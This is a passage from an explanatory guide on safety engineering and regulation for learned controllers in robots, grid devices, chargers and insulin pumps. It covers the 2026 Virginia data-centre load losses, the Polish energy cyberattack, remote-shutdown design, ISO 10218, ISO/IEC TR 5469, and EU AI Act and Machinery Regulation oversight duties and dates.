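A similar loss of about 1,500 MW followed in February 2025. On 22 July 2026, Virginia had a loss more than twice that size, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event*. PJM runs the transmission grid across Virginia and much of the surrounding region, and Dominion is the local utility. Another line fault led data centres to drop 2,970 MW of load. This raised the voltage, which led a second group to drop another 1,099 MW. The companies put the total at about 3,800 MW, slightly less than the sum of these preliminary figures.

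The timeline in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) shows that the second group of data centres left the grid 67 seconds after the first. The first of two reactors, which lower the voltage, came on 85 seconds after the second group left. The grid's frequency peaked at 60.092 Hz, and this time the data centres returned within 30 minutes. PJM corrected the imbalance within nine minutes (the rules allow 30), but neither PJM nor Dominion prevented the second loss.

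North American authorities had begun to act before this, mostly without binding rules. NERC's May alert, *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), sets out seven actions for grid companies, including collecting the settings of data centres' backup supplies, installing fault recorders and, where possible, testing new sites with the voltage 10% above and below normal. A change to a site's settings, or its conversion from cryptocurrency mining to AI training, should trigger a new review. The companies didn't have to carry out the actions, but they had to report on their progress by 3 August.

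Binding rules are now on their way:

- FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), an order from 16 July, gave NERC until 31 December to file mandatory standards for data centres and similar loads. NERC must also submit a plan for further standards by 1 March 2027.
- NERC's *Standards Announcement Project 2026-02 Computational Loads* (2026) names the three main drafts. They cover connection and modelling, operating data and communications, and protection and disturbance monitoring. The last borrows language from the recording standard for solar and wind plants, according to Texas RE, the regional reliability body for Texas.
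- The standards had passed their final ballot by mid-October, as Walton (2026), in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, reported. They would apply to loads of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or more.
- NERC and PJM each submitted proposals to FERC in November, according to Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*.

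NERC's first standards don't require data centres to ride through a disturbance, and their failure to do so caused the trouble. PJM expects NERC to add this requirement in 2027. In the meantime, PJM has proposed making ride-through compulsory for sites of 50 MW or more from 16 January 2027 (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability*, 2026). Existing sites would have at least a year to comply. The proposal also responds to a June order in which FERC criticised PJM's existing rules for lacking such a requirement (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Proposes Reliability Standards to Manage Large Load Disconnection Events*, 2026).

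The size threshold leaves out some loads that can disturb the grid. In May, NERC was still considering a threshold of 20 MW and 60 kV. The 60 points of consumption in the 2024 disturbance lost an average of about 25 MW each, so some of them may fall below the new threshold, unless they belong to larger sites. A 7 kW home charger falls far below it, although a fleet of them can switch 700 MW. The chargers' maker has to set its own limits on simultaneous switching, preferably after asking the grid operator how large a jump in load the local network can absorb.

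### The attack on Polish energy sites

Operators in Virginia could at least see what had happened, but a cyberattack in Poland on 29 December 2025 took that ability away from operators there. According to CERT Polska, the national computer emergency response team, the attack affected more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a heat and power plant that supplies almost half a million customers. The farms kept producing electricity, and customers kept their heating.

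The damage at the farms was mainly to oversight, because they lost communication with the distribution system operator, the company that runs the local power network. In a February 2026 alert, CISA described this as a loss of view and control. A network operator normally uses such a link to monitor a farm's output, see which switches are open, and order the farm to reduce power or disconnect. Without the link, the operator could estimate the farms' output from measurements elsewhere on the network, but it couldn't tell what state the equipment was in. If a line had become overloaded, staff would have had to telephone the farm, drive there, or disconnect a whole section of the network.

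The local controllers needed no instructions to keep running, which was fortunate for the electricity supply, although CERT Polska judged that even losing all the affected farms would not have threatened the stability of the Polish grid at the time. But a device that runs normally and can't be reached is hard to oversee, because steady output is weak evidence that its settings and limits are still the ones its owner chose. The operator would have known even less if the farms had used a learned agent instead of conventional controls, whose next action an engineer could largely predict.

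The attack also damaged the internal software of some devices, so staff couldn't repair them by sending an update. CISA warned that equipment can be permanently damaged if it doesn't verify its software, which is another reason for the signature check in step 1. An owner should also keep spare controllers and an offline copy of their settings, and work out how long it would take to visit every site. If two technicians can each restore two sites a day, 30 sites take about eight working days.

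### Remote shutdown

If every device has a remote off switch, an operator could use a single command to stop all those online after an incident. In a fleet of 100,000 chargers with 95% online, that could stop 95,000 within seconds. This is much faster than an update, and it may be the only way to prevent further injuries while engineers look for the cause. It would be hard to justify having no way to stop a delivery robot with a dangerous motion model remotely.

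The same command can also cause the kind of correlated failure it is meant to protect against. If the 95,000 chargers are all in use, stopping them removes 665 MW at once, almost as much as the faulty rule would. An employee could select the wrong group, or an attacker could steal the key. The update system already carries a similar risk, but updates go out in stages, which gives people time to notice a mistake. An emergency command skips those stages because it has to act quickly.

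The design of the command can reduce the danger:

- It should withdraw the agent's authority and leave the device running on a simple program. A charger can follow a fixed overnight schedule, and an insulin pump can return to its programmed rates. An arm first moves to its approved exit state.
- It should only be able to reduce what the device may do. Someone who stole the key could then stop the agents, but couldn't raise a power limit or install software.
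- Each charger should wait for a random time before it changes its load. The charger has to apply this delay itself, because an attacker who controls the server could remove a delay there. Local protection must cover any danger during the wait.
- Two people should have to approve the command, and the maker should test it regularly on a small group.
- The owner should have a physical switch that works without the maker's server. If the maker goes bankrupt, this may be the only one left.

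With these restrictions, a remote command to withdraw the agent's authority is worth having for most fleets. A remote command to cut all power is much harder to justify, and would be dangerous for a device such as an insulin pump.

For chargers that are offline, the maker has to rely on the expiry times described earlier. If permissions last seven days, a faulty agent could run for up to a week. Shorter permissions limit the harm sooner but make the fleet depend more on the server that renews them. If the chargers renew their permissions every hour and the server then fails for eight days, all 100,000 agents will lose their authority within an hour of each other, a week after their last renewal. The maker can avoid this by giving each permission a random length between five and nine days. The agents would then lose their authority over four days, at about 25,000 a day, and the maker would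 still have five days to repair the server before the first ones did.

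## Checking the design against standards and law

A maker of edge agents may have set sensible limits, tested the fallback and kept good records, and still have to prove it to an authority or a customer. The proof they accept depends on what the product is and where the maker sells it, so the maker should work in this order:

1. Identify the product and the jurisdiction. One learned model can fall under machinery law in a robot arm, medical device law in an insulin pump and electricity rules in a grid battery.
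2. Find the safety functions. The strictest requirements usually apply to them, and the definition differs between texts.
3. Determine the evidence for each safety function: how reliable it must be, which tests show that, and whether the maker may assess the product itself or has to involve an independent body.
4. List the hazards that no standard covers. For each one, the maker has to write its own requirement and test, and record why the remaining risk is acceptable.

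A maker who starts at step 3 with a familiar standard can collect a great deal of evidence about the wrong function.

### Law, standards and guidance

| Type | Examples | If a maker ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Binding law | The EU's AI Act, Machinery Regulation and Medical Device Regulation; NERC standards that FERC has approved | Authorities can impose penalties, and in the EU they can also stop sales or order a recall |
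| Voluntary standard | ISO 10218 for industrial robots, IEC 61508 for functional safety | No direct penalty, but the maker needs another way to show that the product is safe |
| Guidance | CISA's 2025 principles, the FDA's advice on closed-loop devices | No direct penalty, but a regulator or customer may ask for the reasons |

A contract can make a voluntary standard compulsory for a supplier, and EU law gives some standards legal effect. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the Official Journal, authorities presume that a product built to it meets the legal requirements that the standard covers. Makers may use another method, but they must then show that it meets those requirements. The presumption doesn't cover hazards the standard leaves out, and it doesn't apply to a new edition until the Commission publishes that edition's reference.

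The United States has no federal safety rule specifically for industrial robots. Employers have a general duty to protect workers from recognised hazards, and an inspector can use a voluntary standard as evidence that the industry recognised a particular hazard.

### Which functions are safety functions

Three definitions matter for a robot arm sold in the EU:

- The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase the risk.
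- IEC 61508, which ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) quotes, defines it as a function intended to achieve or maintain a safe state with respect to a specific hazardous event.
- Under the AI Act, as the European Union amended it in July 2026, a component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. A component whose failure would endanger people or property also counts as a "safety component", whatever its purpose.

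For the arm that lifts parcels from a conveyor belt, the definitions give these results:

| Part of the arm | Is its purpose protective? | Would its failure endanger someone? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laser scanner that stops the arm | Yes | Yes | Safety function under all three definitions |
| Learned camera system that slows the arm near people | Yes | Yes, if nothing else slows the arm | Safety function under all three definitions |
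| Learned agent that selects the grips | No | Depends on what the independent safety layer blocks | Not a safety function, but possibly a safety component under the AI Act |
| Software that predicts wear in the gripper | No | Usually not | Neither |

The third row is the difficult one. The 2026 amendment excludes AI that serves only purposes such as performance optimisation, convenience or the non-safety side of quality control, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A maker therefore can't avoid the rules by calling an emergency brake "driver assistance". But the maker of the parcel arm can argue that a bad grip injures nobody because the safety layer stops the arm first. That argument depends on what the layer detects. If it detects people near the arm but not a crate slipping out of the gripper above them, the agent's failure can still injure someone.

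The Machinery Regulation defines "safety component" more narrowly, as a part sold separately that the machine could run without. The definition expressly includes software. A company that sells a person-detection program for other makers' robots may therefore be selling a safety component, which needs its own conformity assessment.

### What the robot standards require

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 deals with the robot and Part 2 with the complete application, including the gripper, the workpieces and the surrounding cell. Its 2025 revision took nearly eight years, according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). Four changes affect an edge agent:

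- Explicit safety functions. The previous edition often only implied which functions had to meet functional safety requirements. If a standard merely sets a speed limit, a builder might enforce it in the same software that runs the agent. If the standard names the limit as a safety function with a required reliability, the builder has to design and test it accordingly.
- Two robot classes. Class I is for small robots with little force and speed, and Class II is for the others. The functional safety requirements depend on the class. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* notes that the standard also sets out how to measure the maximum force of a Class I robot. An arm that carries 20 kg crates belongs in Class II.
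- Collaborative applications. The revision absorbs ISO/TS 15066, the source of the separation formula used earlier. An arm that is safe beside a worker when it holds a sponge may be dangerous when it holds a knife, so the builder has to assess the whole application and not just the arm.
- Cybersecurity, as far as it affects safety. An attacker who raises the arm's speed limit is a matter for the standard, but one who steals production figures isn't.

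Part 1 doesn't treat the robot as a complete machine, so a certificate for the arm doesn't show that the parcel station is safe. Whoever combines the arm with a gripper, a conveyor and a camera also needs Part 2. The standard excludes robots for surgery, healthcare and consumer services. ANSI's list of the main changes includes nothing about learned behaviour, so a maker can meet the standard's requirements on stopping, speed and separation and still need its own way to test how the agent chooses its grips.

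For industrial mobile robots such as warehouse carts, the Association for Advancing Automation (A3), a US trade body, publishes a separate series called R15.08. Parts 1 and 2 are for the companies that build the robots and those that install them. Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026) reports that the new third part, ANSI/A3 R15.08-3-2026, covers the user's responsibilities in daily operation, including managing risks and training employees.

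This part of the series is needed because much of a cart's safety depends on decisions the user makes long after the sale. A warehouse may move its shelves, polish its floor or reroute carts past the canteen. Any of these changes can invalidate the maker's stopping distances without the maker knowing. To apply the standard to an edge agent, the user should name the person who approves changes to the cart's limits, repeat the time test after a change of layout or software, and train both the day and night shifts. The standard is voluntary, so a supplier or insurer who wants the user to follow it must require it in the contract.

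### Classifying AI by what it does for safety

Established functional safety standards don't deal with AI, and some forbid its use in safety functions, according to ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report. The report covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions.

The report combines two ratings. One concerns how well engineers can verify the technology:

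- Class I: existing functional safety standards are enough to develop and check it.
- Class II: existing standards aren't enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that supply the missing evidence.
- Class III: nobody knows a set of methods that would be enough.

These classes are unrelated to the robot classes in ISO 10218. A two-input network that an engineer can test completely might belong in Class I. The maker of a network that must recognise workers in any posture from camera images would have to argue for Class II, and may not succeed.

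The other rating, the usage level, depends on the AI's role:

| Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|
| Makes automatic decisions in a safety function | A camera system that stops the arm when it detects a person |
| Supports a safety function without making its decisions | A model that reports a dirty scanner window |
| Helps engineers develop a safety function | A program that proposes settings for the scanner |
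| Works outside the safety function but affects it | A grip agent whose dangerous commands the safety layer has to block |
| Works outside the safety function and can't affect it | A model that predicts gripper wear on a separate computer |

The same Class III model is a serious problem in the first role and may be acceptable in the last. The grip agent needs more thought, because it determines how often the safety layer has to act. If the agent issues dangerous commands ten times as often after an update, harm also occurs ten times as often, even though the safety layer hasn't changed. A maker should therefore set a maximum rate of interventions for the agent and check the actual rate after every update.

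If the maker can't show directly that a model complies with existing standards, the technical report suggests working through three stages: acquiring the data, deriving the model from it, and producing outputs in operation. The maker sets acceptance criteria for each stage. For a camera system that detects workers, the data might have to include people kneeling, carrying boxes or wearing dark clothes. The trained model would have to miss less than a set share of the people in each of these groups, and the finished system would have to produce its result within a fixed time on the robot's own computer.

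The report also warns about models that keep learning after installation. Their behaviour moves away from what engineers tested, and frequent cases can crowd out rare but critical ones. A camera system that sees ten thousand people walking upright for every one lying on the floor may get better at recognising people who are walking and worse at recognising people on the floor. For a safety function, it is safer to freeze the model and release each new version through the staged procedure in the previous section.

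Nemko, a testing and certification company, points out that a technical report is informative and contains no mandatory requirements. ISO and IEC are therefore preparing a successor, the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 22440, which keeps the same three situations, according to BSI. It has three parts:

- Part 1 will contain requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, an entry in the German standards body's catalogue, lists it as a project.
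- Part 2 will give guidance, as set out in BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*.
- Part 3 will contain examples. The catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* shows that the vote on the committee draft closed on 11 April 2026.

A committee draft is an early version that national bodies comment on, and its text can still change considerably. Until the specification is published, a supplier who claims to comply with TS 22440 can only mean a draft. A buyer can more usefully ask for the class and role of every model in the machine, with the supplier's reasons for assigning them, and for IEC 61508 evidence for the conventional safety functions.

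### What Article 14 requires when nobody can react in time

Article 14 of the AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* adds that makers have to supply instructions and mechanisms that help the overseer decide when to intervene. The overseer must be able to do five things, as far as this is appropriate and proportionate:

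- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe state.

For example, this works differently for a grid battery's slow and fast decisions. The table assumes that the battery's agent counts as high-risk, which is uncertain for reasons explained below.

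| What the overseer must be able to do | The next day's charging plan | Response to a sudden fall in frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Notice abnormal behaviour | Compare the plan with the forecast | Review recordings of earlier responses |
| Remain aware of automation bias | See an independent estimate beside the plan | Replay real disturbances instead of relying on the vendor's summary |
| Interpret the output | Read the reasons for each charging period | See the measured and the calculated frequency side by side |
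| Override or reverse it | Reject the plan | Impossible for a single response, but the operator can select a conventional response in advance |
| Stop it safely | Interrupt the charging | Too late for the first response, but the operator can prevent the next one |

On a strict reading of the Act, an agent that acts within a second or two can't comply, because nobody can override its decision in that particular situation. That reading would in effect ban learned controllers from fast safety functions. The Act's wording gives some support to a more flexible reading. Oversight measures have to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, and the maker may build them into the system before selling it. Recital 73 in the Act's introductory text (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) mentions built-in operational constraints "that cannot be overridden by the system itself". Operating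 limits enforced by an independent safety layer fit this description.

The flexible reading is more convincing, but people are still needed under it. The same recital says that, where appropriate, the system should respond to its human operator and the people overseeing it should have the competence, training and authority to do so. Recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties by themselves. No court can have applied Article 14 yet, because its obligations start in December 2027 at the earliest.

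A maker can prepare by using the time test to sort the agent's decisions. For decisions a person can approve or interrupt, the maker shows that the person gets the necessary information in time. For decisions that people can only constrain beforehand, the maker shows who set the limits, what enforces them, how an operator can withdraw the agent's authority and who reviews its behaviour afterwards. A stop button alone would be poor evidence of effective oversight for a robot arm that can reach a worker in 0.6 seconds. IAPP also notes that human oversight doesn't address every risk.

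### The Machinery Regulation

The EU's Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe. The Regulation applies to assemblies with a drive system and at least one moving part, so it covers the robot arm. It excludes transformers, high-voltage switchgear, most road vehicles, and research machines for temporary use in laboratories. It also excludes computing equipment and low-voltage switchgear if another EU directive covers them, so a battery inverter or a network controller will normally fall outside it.

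Its annex on health and safety sets requirements for machines with "self-evolving" behaviour. The control system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible at all times to correct the machine to keep it safe. There are also logging duties.

Autonomous mobile machines also need, where relevant, a supervisory function that sends information to a remote supervisor. The supervisor may stop or start the machine or send it to a safe position, but only while they can see its working area, directly or through a camera, and its protective devices work. The machine must not operate while the supervisory function is inactive. The maker of a delivery cart has to reconcile this rule with the choice of fallback for a cart that loses its link in an aisle, since stopping immediately may be the more dangerous option.

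For most machines, the maker may carry out the conformity assessment. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that need a third party, and two of them concern AI:

- safety components with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour that use machine learning to ensure safety functions
- machinery with embedded systems of this kind.

The Regulation's criteria for putting a category on this list resemble the earlier ratings of an agent's authority. They include the severity and reversibility of the harm, the number of people it could affect and the possibility of avoiding it. Uncertainty about how to assess the risk of a new technology is one reason for requiring third-party assessment.

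The parcel arm with a learned grip agent and a conventional scanner is outside both categories because its safety functions don't rely on machine learning. If the maker replaces the scanner with a learned camera system, an independent body may have to assess the arm. "Self-evolving" clearly covers a model that keeps learning after the sale. It's less clear whether the term covers a model that the maker trained and then froze, so a maker should settle this with an assessment body before completing the design.

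The maker then compiles a technical file and signs a declaration of conformity. If sensor data controls safety-related operations in an autonomous machine, the file should describe the system's capabilities and limitations and how the maker developed and tested it. EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work, lists the annexes that set out the assessment procedures. These include type-examination, in which an independent body examines a representative machine, and full quality assurance, in which the body assesses the maker's quality system.

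A later change can require a new assessment. The Regulation defines a substantial modification as a physical or digital change that the manufacturer didn't plan, that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and that requires certain new protective measures. Suppose a warehouse installs a model that lets the arm reach across an aisle, and must connect another scanner to the safety controller to protect people there. The warehouse may have made a substantial modification, in which case it takes over the manufacturer's legal duties. An update that the manufacturer foresaw and assessed isn't a substantial modification, so planning updates in advance helps with robots, as it does with medical devices in the United States.

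### Which dates apply to which product

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, partly because the necessary standards were late. The date these duties start to apply to a product depends on why its AI counts as high-risk.

Under Article 6(1), AI is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the law requires a third party to assess that product. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include safety components in the supply of electricity.

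**Robot arm.** The Omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. High-risk AI in Section B products is subject to only a few of the Act's provisions, such as the classification rule and an article that lets member states permit tests in real conditions. Article 14 does not apply. Instead, the Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts (rules it adopts under powers from Parliament and Council), which must apply by 2 August 2028. These acts must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements, including human oversight, and its rules on quality management, log retention, monitoring after sale and incident reporting.

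The additions will cover only high-risk AI. The parcel arm with a conventional scanner needs no third-party assessment, so its grip agent isn't high-risk even if its failure could injure someone. This sensibly gives makers a reason to keep AI out of the safety function. But the law will set few specific requirements for the agent itself, so the conventional layer has to be safe enough to justify their absence.

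**Grid controller.** A neural network that replaces a protective relay would probably be a safety component in the supply of electricity, because its purpose is protective. The AI Act's high-risk duties, including Article 14, would then apply from 2 December 2027. An agent that only chooses the cheapest hours for charging is closer to performance optimisation. A fleet of home chargers falls between the two. One charger that switches off by mistake endangers nobody, but if 100,000 do so together, the grid loses 700 MW of demand. The Act's definition of a safety component refers to the failure of a component, so it is unclear whether a maker must consider all the chargers failing at once, though a careful maker would.

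EU medical device law already applies to the **insulin pump** and puts closed-loop systems in its highest risk class, so an independent body has to assess them. Medical devices remain in Section A of the AI Act's Annex I, so the Act's high-risk duties apply directly to the pump from 2 August 2028 if its dosing algorithm counts as AI under the Act. The Omnibus also requires the Commission to adopt acts by 2 August 2027 that specify where these duties may be limited because other EU product law already gives equal or better protection. A pump maker won't know the full list of duties before then.

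| Date | Robot arm | Grid controller | Insulin pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until 19 January 2027 | Machinery Directive | Grid connection rules | Medical Device Regulation |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation | No change | No change |
| 2 December 2027 | No change | AI Act's high-risk duties, if the AI is a safety component in electricity supply | No change |
| 2 August 2028 | AI requirements within the Machinery Regulation, if the AI is high-risk | No change | AI Act's high-risk duties |

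The rules differ in how they treat existing products. The Machinery Regulation applies to each individual machine according to the date its maker first supplies it. A robot arm supplied on 19 January 2027 falls under the old Directive, while an identical one supplied two days later falls under the Regulation.

Under the AI Act, exemption from the high-risk duties depends on when the first unit of a type and model was sold. If a pump maker sells the first unit of a new model in July 2028, it can keep selling that model for years without meeting those duties, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Such a change may come soon if the pump uses a learned model, but the maker also has a reason to put off major improvements, because they would end the exemption. A hospital that buys pumps in 2029 should therefore ask whether the model relies on the exemption.

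### The dispute over machinery

Supporters of the change expect less duplication. A robot with a learned anti-collision system could have fallen under both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act. According to EUROGIP, a manufacturer should no longer have to assess the safety component under one law and the complete machine under the other. Until specific standards exist, the Omnibus also lets manufacturers use AI Act standards to show that they meet the Machinery Regulation's AI requirements.

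The saving may be smaller than it sounds, because makers of Section A products already avoid going through two complete procedures. The AI Act makes its requirements part of the assessment under the product's own law. Machinery makers will still benefit from having one main legal text and one set of documents. Intertek's *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out* argues that the change simplifies the legal route but not the engineering, because the maker still has to show what the machine does when its AI is wrong, degraded or unavailable. The argument is sound, although Intertek sells this kind of assessment and profits if manufacturers start early.

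In the Social Europe article with the forklift example, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) objects to the change, which it attributes to sustained lobbying by parts of the machinery industry. It says the AI Act already had ways to prevent duplication. It fears a gap in worker protection until August 2028 and weaker rules after that. It argues that standards can't fill the gap because they explain how to meet a legal requirement but can't create one. It also worries that lawmakers could narrow the definition of a safety component further and leave out systems such as AI-supported braking.

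The dates only partly support the complaint about a gap. If machinery had stayed in Section A, the AI Act's duties would have applied to it from the same day, 2 August 2028. The general postponement caused the delay from the original date of 2 August 2027. The Machinery Regulation also applies some rules to learned systems from January 2027, although it has no equivalent of the AI Act's detailed requirements for training data.

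The ETUC's concern about certainty is stronger. The duties for an insulin pump begin on the fixed date unless lawmakers change the Act again, but the Commission still has to write those for a robot arm, and Parliament or the Council can object. If the Commission's acts are late, high-risk AI in machinery will have no equivalent duties in the meantime. The list of provisions that the acts must reflect also omits Article 26 of the AI Act, which requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. Workplace safety law requires employers to train their staff, but not specifically in overseeing AI.

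EUROGIP likewise expects the practical effect to depend on the content of the acts. A manufacturer can reduce uncertainty by designing for the AI Act's requirements now, since the new rules have to ensure a consistent level of protection. An employer who buys a robot before August 2028 can write the most important requirements into the contract, such as access to test results, a description of known limitations and a named contact for incidents.

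### The three products compared

The table summarises the position in the EU and adds the technical standards discussed earlier. The last row is a starting point for step 4.

| | Robot arm | Grid controller | Insulin pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Oversight** | The Machinery Regulation requires that people can correct a self-evolving machine. Duties like those in Article 14 follow by August 2028 for high-risk AI only. | Article 14 applies from December 2027 if the AI is a safety component. | Article 14 applies from August 2028, in addition to medical device law. |
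| **Fail-safe design** | ISO 10218 covers safety functions, and IEC 60204-1 the stop categories. | Connection rules cover ride-through, as IEEE 1547 does in the United States. | IEC 60601-1-10 covers closed-loop control, including fallback modes. |
| **Third-party assessment** | Compulsory if self-evolving machine learning ensures a safety function. Otherwise the maker can usually assess the arm. | The AI Act requires none for this use. The grid operator may demand tests. | Compulsory under medical device law. |
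| **Remaining gaps** | No published standard sets requirements for learned person detection. The grip agent has few rules of its own. | The law doesn't clearly cover many small devices that fail together. | Most pumps have no second glucose sensor, and a model sold before August 2028 may be exempt from the AI Act's high-risk duties. |
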